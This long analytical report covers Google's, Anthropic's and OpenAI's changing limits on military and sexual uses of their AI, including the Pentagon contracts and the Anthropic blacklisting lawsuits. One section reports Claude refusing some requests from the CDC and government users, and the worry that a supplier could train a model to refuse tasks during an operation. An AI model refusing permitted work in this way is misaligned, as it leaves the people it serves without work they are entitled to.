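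Existing cloud contracts were already in tension with the pledge. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", but training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including the Ministry of Defense, could use Google tools for face detection and object tracking.

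Google had therefore promised not to support certain kinds of surveillance while giving up the right to cut off a customer that might carry them out. Deleting the clause removed that conflict, but the conflict had existed for almost four years, so Nimbus does not explain why Google acted in February 2025. The contract is better evidence that the pledge had never much restricted sales of general-purpose cloud services.

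Donald Trump had also returned to office 15 days before Google's post. Google had a lot to lose from a hostile administration, and Turner cites its antitrust cases and its large share of government contracts. These pressures are well documented for 2026, but no public evidence connects them to the 2025 decision. Google's decision also came soon after the moves by Meta and Anthropic, so its timing can't be used to distinguish the new administration's influence from that of competitors.

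Finally, Google's staff had less power to object than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, described the change in Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Layoffs had made workers more cautious, and executives hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize. Their weaker position helps explain why Google could drop the pledge with little resistance, but not why it wanted to.

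Of the four, competition has the strongest evidence, followed closely by government demand. Google was one of four companies that won Pentagon prototype contracts five months later, but it is unknown whether Google already expected its contract in February.

### From office chatbots to classified networks

Google's military work grew quickly after the change. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini. By June 2026, the platform had grown from 80,000 users to 1.5 million (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini there until August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

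Classified work was more contentious. Turner writes that on January 9, 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". In February it moved to exclude Anthropic, which had refused those terms. Through March, senior managers at Google assured Turner that the company's leaders would never sign such a deal.

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified AI work on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its existing Pentagon contract, and a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The contract is not public. The Information first reported its terms, which the table below compares with what is known of OpenAI's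 agreement.

| Subject | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Model "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
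| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

The important difference is that OpenAI's contract uses "shall not" where Google's uses "should not". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. On Bullock's reading, Google must also remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But Bullock cautioned that unpublished clauses could undermine the parts of OpenAI's contract that look stronger.

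In the reported wording, the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, even the nonbinding language would permit mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

Google says in its defense that it is only selling access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms. A spokesperson gave examples of uses such as logistics, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance, and said the company still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the military also uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information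 reports* (2026). On May 1, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed "warfighting" among the purposes of its deals with Google and seven other companies.

Google has refused some weapons work since dropping the pledge. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Withdrawing from the contest is consistent with signing the classified deal if Google still distinguishes between custom and general-purpose technology, as it did in 2018 and in its 2025 post. A drone swarm controller is a custom weapons project, whereas Gemini is a general-purpose model that the Pentagon uses.

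That distinction made more sense when general-purpose tools meant storage and spreadsheets. A general-purpose model can now help plan an attack without any custom development. Turner also sees a problem with Google's review process. The company says it weighs benefits against risks, but under an "any lawful use" contract it will usually not know what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini, so it has little information on which to base that judgment.

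### Staff protest without a result

Google employees objected to the deal before the company signed it. Turner organized a petition in which more than 250 DeepMind employees asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose the deal. Dean had signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026. Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on military contracts. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose whether Google's leaders had overridden it. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment.

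On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking Google to reject all classified work. They argued that this was the only reliable protection, because harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never announced it internally. In a memo to staff, the company said it "proudly" worked with the military.

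Several people have resigned since. A Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no power to veto those uses, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"). Liguori objected to both the Israeli and American contracts. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after news of the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. Dean also left by August, but nothing public links that departure to the deal.

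The protesters have won one concession. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Liguori had spoken out despite being bound by that clause for life, and Breese credits her with helping to bring about the change. The concession may make future protests easier, but it does not change any military contract.

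One difference from 2018 is that more employees protested then, with thousands signing the Maven petition. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Google gave up one contract and some future business in 2018, but by 2026 the government had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from defense contracts. Seven other companies were also accepting similar terms, so Google's managers could argue that a refusal would not keep AI off classified networks.

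### Why Google's pledge lasted longer than Meta's ban

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Meta made an exception to its ban less than 16 months after releasing Llama 2, the first version open to general commercial use, in July 2023.

Part of the difference comes from how the two restrictions began. Google's employees had fought for the pledge, and dropping it soon afterward would have meant repeating the Maven dispute. Meta's ban was a line in a license, and no comparable group had pushed for it. Google also had less need to change its rule, because it could sell cloud services to governments under the pledge. Meta's license prohibited almost anything a defense contractor might do with Llama, even summarizing maintenance manuals.

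Still, Google restrained itself less than the length of the pledge suggests. For more than half the time the pledge was in force, the company was also bound by the Nimbus contract. Until about 2023, the Pentagon was not seeking general-purpose chatbots on today's scale, so after the first year there were few occasions when keeping the pledge would have cost Google much money. The pledge lasted just over a year once rivals began competing for that market.

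In March 2026, 13 months after Google deleted the pledge, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because of the 2018 protest and Google's withdrawal from Maven. Some in the Trump administration worried that Google might back out again even if it agreed to broad military use.

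## Anthropic keeps two military limits against the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the terms that OpenAI and Google accepted. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to remove the company's products from every federal agency and military contractor. But Anthropic had spent almost two years loosening its rules for government customers, and by the end of the negotiations it was asking for only these two limits.

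### What Anthropic had already allowed

The version of Anthropic's general usage policy that took effect in September 2025 banned designing or producing weapons. It also banned tracking people's location or communications without their consent, including for battlefield management. Anthropic gave government customers looser terms in stages. The fullest account of the later stages is the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

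| Date | Step | What it allowed beyond the general policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Exceptions for selected agencies | Legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon | Mainly a new route to Claude, on classified systems |
| March 2025 | Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, models for national security customers | Use without the live safeguards that can block harmful requests on the commercial version |
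| July 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | Paid work on AI across the department, with the two limits still in force |
| By January 2026 | Separate usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners | Offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

Permitting offensive cyber operations is probably the largest of these changes. When Anthropic announced its exceptions in 2024, it said its bans on malicious cyber operations and on the design or use of weapons would still apply to the agencies covered by the exceptions. A hacking operation by the US military may not count as "malicious", but few readers of the 2024 post would have expected Anthropic to permit one.

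Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had agreed during the negotiations to drop every restriction except the two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But Lin wrote that it agreed to drop "most" of them. With only the two limits left, the Pentagon could apparently have used Claude to help choose targets for weapons under human control, or to carry out mass surveillance of foreigners.

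Anthropic also had no practical way to enforce the two limits. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic might never find out. OpenAI's agreement has looser wording but, by OpenAI's account, gives the company more technical control.

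### From memorandum to blacklist

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

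Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told Michael that the limits were judgments about how the models behave, not attempts to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

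On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand official policy. In a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", his memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The memorandum applied to all suppliers, but it must have left Michael less room to agree to exceptions for one of them.

That same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Both sides had now taken public positions that would be embarrassing to abandon.

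They met on February 24. According to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the military needs a supplier that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

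Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying in a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses are beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

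The government's response came in several parts, which differed in how far they reached:

- On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with the company.
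- The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. Under the law that Lin examined, it kept Anthropic out of contracts involving national security systems.
- On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done the most damage, because Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, also work for the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

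Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, cut off Claude within days. Michael was still negotiating, and on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. OpenAI had announced its own agreement on the day of the deadline.

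### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. A company that the government excludes under the newer law, from 2018, must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
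|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Early ruling | March 26: injunction for Anthropic | April 8: refusal to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin's March injunction blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

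Less than two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The order determined who would bear the risk while the case was pending, and the judges agreed to hear it quickly. Anthropic's victory in California had given it only partial relief, since the second designation still kept contractors from using Claude on defense contracts.

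In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused Section 3252. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

The D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

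Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*, attributes the split to differences between the two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person", so the 2018 law is easier to apply to an American company that nobody accuses of working for an enemy.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because both courts also considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its views, a constitutional question that doesn't depend on either statute. Lin found direct evidence that it had, but the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the claim, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges' disagreement over how far to trust the government's explanation seems to have mattered at least as much as the difference between the statutes.

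### The case for the Pentagon

The government's best argument rests on the fact that nobody can fully inspect an AI model, and that its behavior depends on training the supplier controls. A company with strong views on how the military should act might build those views into a model, and the military might discover this only when the model refused to work during an operation. Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect". At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

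The government could point to some incidents. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its requests. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve a request.

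Another question is who should decide. Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei himself accepted that the government makes military decisions. Someone could share Anthropic's worries about surveillance and still think that Congress should address them, rather than a supplier through its contract.

The details make the incidents less alarming. The disease agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude in the military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority nonetheless wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

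### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have switched to one of its other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Instead, the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's openly stated contract terms with a power that Congress had created to deal with hidden sabotage.

The technical evidence in Lin's court also favored Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model and decide whether to deploy it. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and focused on the risk that a future version might be compromised.

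The government's own behavior is even harder to explain. It threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating after the designation, and held talks that spring about using Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model. Hegseth announced the designation one business day before Michael's four-page risk memorandum, which was supposed to be its basis. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official running the negotiations. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

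The Pentagon can partly answer the argument about testing, because tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions. But this is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining reason was that it distrusted Anthropic. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude, let alone agencies that have nothing to do with the military.

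### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's reading of the 2018 law gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. It also said an American company had received less of a hearing than foreign groups accused of terrorism. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

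Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

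It is unclear whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. It was using the model in the conflict with Iran around the time of the April ruling, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. News reports cited by Lin said that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, began deploying Mythos that month. The 180-day removal period would have ended around September 1, unless the court rulings interrupted it.

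Accounts of the contracts also conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation and began removing Claude, but government lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Pentagon may have canceled only some of its contracts, or reversed course after the March injunction.

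Private contractors have reason to stop using Anthropic's products regardless, because those that depend on the Pentagon may not want to wait and see which court prevails. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors in October to consider whether to drop the products entirely.

### What holding the limits cost

Anthropic estimated in court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It also estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

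Anthropic gave these figures while trying to persuade a judge that it had been harmed, and the largest is a forecast of what would happen without the injunction. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic now put its actual lost business in the billions. The government pointed out that investors had raised their valuation of the company since the dispute began. The higher valuation suggests that the overall damage was bearable, though one part of the business could still have lost heavily.

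Even a fraction of the estimated loss would exceed the Pentagon contract's maximum value of $200 million. Anthropic also knew roughly what it was risking, because Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days before Amodei refused.

### Why Anthropic held them

Anthropic says it acted on principle. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Principle may well be the main reason, but the company's principles had been compatible with giving up most of its other restrictions, so they don't fully explain why it kept these two.

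Reputation probably helps explain why Anthropic kept the limits. It presents itself as the AI company most concerned with safety, and Amodei had written publicly about these two dangers. Giving in after that would have been a very visible retreat, whereas few outsiders would have noticed if a government contract had dropped an intelligence restriction. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". But Anthropic had already taken its position in private by early December, before the January essay, so the limits can't have come from a desire for publicity, though publicity may have made them harder to abandon.

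There is less evidence about staff, and no public document shows Anthropic's employees demanding that it refuse. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and later resignations at Google suggest that a company competing for the same researchers might lose some if it signed. Amodei clearly wanted employees to see the refusal as a matter of integrity. In an internal memo on February 27, which The Information later published, he told them that Anthropic was out of favor partly because it had "held our red lines with integrity".

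Business customers were, if anything, a reason for Anthropic to give in. Anthropic told the court about inquiries from customers who expressed fear and doubt about being associated with it. Some customers may prefer a supplier that stands by its terms, but only worried customers appear in the court record.

The Pentagon's demand was more explicit than any that OpenAI or Google is known to have faced, yet it failed to remove the last two limits, which weakens any simple rule that a powerful buyer always gets its way. It had succeeded with most of the others, however, and the penalty gave every other supplier a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

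### How the limits could lapse

The limit on autonomous weapons is based largely on how reliable Claude is today. If Anthropic decided that a future model was reliable enough, it could drop the limit and say, with some justification, that its principles had not changed. AI models are improving quickly, so this is more than a remote possibility. Anthropic has not published a test that a model would have to pass, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the decision was sound.

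The surveillance limit should last longer, because its main justification is a gap in the law. Better models would make mass surveillance easier and so strengthen the objection. Anthropic could reasonably reconsider if Congress wrote new rules on how agencies may analyze Americans' data. Amodei also argued that Claude might collect more than its user intended, but that concern would fade as the models improved.

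A deal could also narrow the limits with a few extra words while leaving them sounding firm, as with OpenAI's contract. The two sides exchanged drafts until at least March 4, and Lin thought the government might well have settled quietly after punishing Anthropic in public. The final drafts are not public, so it is impossible to tell which side was giving way.

Anthropic's general usage policy is a poor guide to its military limits. The policy's 2025 clauses were much broader than the two limits, covering all weapons, not only autonomous ones, and protecting everyone, not only Americans. But the Pentagon's separate terms had set much of that aside. The revised policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, has the same limitation, since Anthropic can still write looser terms for a government customer. Anthropic has also revised its safety framework, the separate rules for how it develops its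 own models, so it does not treat its written commitments as permanent. If it relaxed the two military limits, the change would probably appear first in a contract that the public cannot read.

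## OpenAI announces erotica for adults, then shelves it

OpenAI's limits on sexual content mainly affect ordinary users. Most of these limits are public, with the detailed rules in its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In October 2025, Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would let adults generate erotica. OpenAI delayed the launch twice, then put the plan on hold in March 2026.

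### How the rules had already loosened

OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed a rule against "NSFW (not safe for work) content" along with five others, such as obeying the law and protecting people's privacy. The table shows how the NSFW rule changed.

| Version | Rule on sexual content between adults | Level of the rule |
|---|---|---|
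| May 2024 | No "NSFW" content | A rule, not a default |
| February 2025 | No erotica, except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" that make it appropriate | "Platform", which developers and users cannot override |
| October 2025 | The same, with "artistic" in place of "creative" | "System", which OpenAI can vary from one group of users to another |

In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reserved the word "prohibited" for sexual content involving minors and reclassified erotica as "sensitive", which meant its models could produce it in some contexts. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI justified the whole revision by appealing to "intellectual freedom", but the post discussed controversial ideas and did not mention sex. In the Spec itself, however, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to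 allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts". OpenAI had therefore disclosed the idea eight months before Altman announced it.

The February change was smaller in practice than it sounds. One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model could write a suggestive version, but an explicit one broke the rule. This seems inconsistent with the exception for creative contexts, since a short story is creative writing. Some users found the limits confusing. One thread on OpenAI's forum was titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, and a user there asked what OpenAI counted as erotica.

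The change in the rule's level of authority may have mattered more. In February, the erotica rule had the same authority as the ban on instructions for making weapons. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company created a higher level, "Root", for rules that nothing can override in any conversation. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec puts the bans on weapons instructions and on sexual content involving minors at the Root level. It puts the erotica rule one level below, where OpenAI can adjust a rule to suit "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)".

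The October release notes don't mention this change, so OpenAI probably made it in September, about a month before Altman's announcement. From then on, OpenAI could allow erotica for adults without rewriting the rule. That doesn't prove the company had already decided to do so, because it also put its rule on complying with local laws at the same level.

OpenAI kept adults from getting erotica through how it trained its models to respond, not through its usage policy. The version of the policy that took effect on October 29, 2025, bans "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". When Davidson and colleagues compared providers' terms that November, three had a rule against sexually explicit content in general, and OpenAI was not one of them.

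### From promise to hold

In mid-October 2025, Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, under the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were among those who quickly criticized the plan. Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults can watch and children can't, and said OpenAI would still refuse content that harms other people.

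Cuban objected mostly on practical grounds. He did not see how OpenAI could keep children out, and he expected parents to stop their children from using ChatGPT at all. Jenny Kim, a lawyer interviewed by the BBC, said that OpenAI was "using people like guinea pigs" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did not launch the feature in December. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, gave early 2026 as the new date, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. In December, OpenAI did release a set of principles for teenagers. Under its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the models should refuse sexualized roleplay, among other things, with users aged 13 to 17.

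In early March 2026, OpenAI delayed the feature again, this time without giving a date. A spokesperson said engineers had "higher priority" work, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and proactive. OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, the spokesperson said, "but getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

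The Financial Times reported on March 25 that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that the feature was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 list no adult mode. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult content option") reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT restricted erotic content. OpenAI's usage policy that took effect on November 20 spells out more protections for minors, including bans on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" and on exposing minors to sexual content. It still doesn't ban consensual erotica for adults, so OpenAI could revive the plan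 without amending the policy.

### Why OpenAI made the promise

User complaints are the best-documented reason OpenAI moved to allow erotica. OpenAI cited requests for a grown-up mode in February 2025, and Wilkins wrote in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that some users had spent months begging Altman to relax the limits. It is harder to tell how many users shared that view. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 American adults, which found that nearly one in three had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. A counseling practice ran the survey, and the figure seems high enough to treat with caution.

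Growth is a plausible motive. In a podcast that August, two months before the announcement, Altman said that OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. He gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example of a temptation OpenAI had resisted. Written erotica is a different product, and Altman may have seen a real difference between the two, but he clearly understood that sexual features could attract users.

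There is less evidence that competition led to the policy change. Built In wrote that intimacy was fast becoming one of the most popular uses of AI, and smaller companies already sold erotic chatbots. But no public document shows that OpenAI was losing customers to them, or that it expected to.

Altman's reason was that people should have "a lot of freedom" to use AI as they want. This fits the February revision and deserves some weight, but it doesn't explain why he promised a launch within two months. According to Futurism, the promise blindsided many staff members and executives, and an imminent launch was out of the question. OpenAI had been considering the idea for most of the year, but Altman seems to have set the December date without checking whether the company could meet it.

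### Age prediction as the condition

The plan depended on distinguishing adults from minors. In October 2025, OpenAI told Fortune that it was building a system to predict whether a user was over 18. If the system was unsure, ChatGPT would treat the user as a minor, but adults could prove their age to unlock adult features.

The system made too many mistakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that it had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder noted that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would have given around 12 million of them access. Most might never have asked for erotica, but even a small share would have been many children.

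The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the share of all users whom the system might misclassify at about 10 percent. That would include adults mistaken for children, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

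That reply is partly fair. Any system of this kind has to trade one error against the other, and OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases was a sensible way to protect children, even if it inconvenienced some adults. But the rule doesn't help when the system assigns a high probability to the wrong age group. OpenAI could have avoided most of the problem by asking everyone who wanted erotica for proof of age. Altman had promised the feature to "verified" adults, yet The Next Web reported that the company relied on age prediction instead of strict identity checks. Identity checks would probably have put off many adults, especially for this kind of content.

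Once the model recognizes a teenager, it also has to behave differently. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Harrison Dupré (October 2026) reported on tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, which found that the safeguards in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not work as promised. OpenAI would have to fix both its recognition of teenagers and these safeguards before it could keep Altman's promise safely.

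### Principle or profit

Almost everything known about the retreat comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal. Other articles mostly repeat those two newspapers, so they add little independent confirmation. The accounts agree on who objected.

OpenAI's council of well-being advisers objected first. They were "furious" and unanimously opposed when the company told them in January that it planned to go ahead, according to Sherwood News. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

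The advisers' worry resembled one OpenAI had already put in writing. Less than two weeks after Altman's announcement, the company added a Root-level section to the Model Spec that discourages its models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Erotic roleplay would not necessarily break that rule, but would make it harder to follow.

Employees raised similar concerns, warning of compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. Some also doubted that erotica served OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

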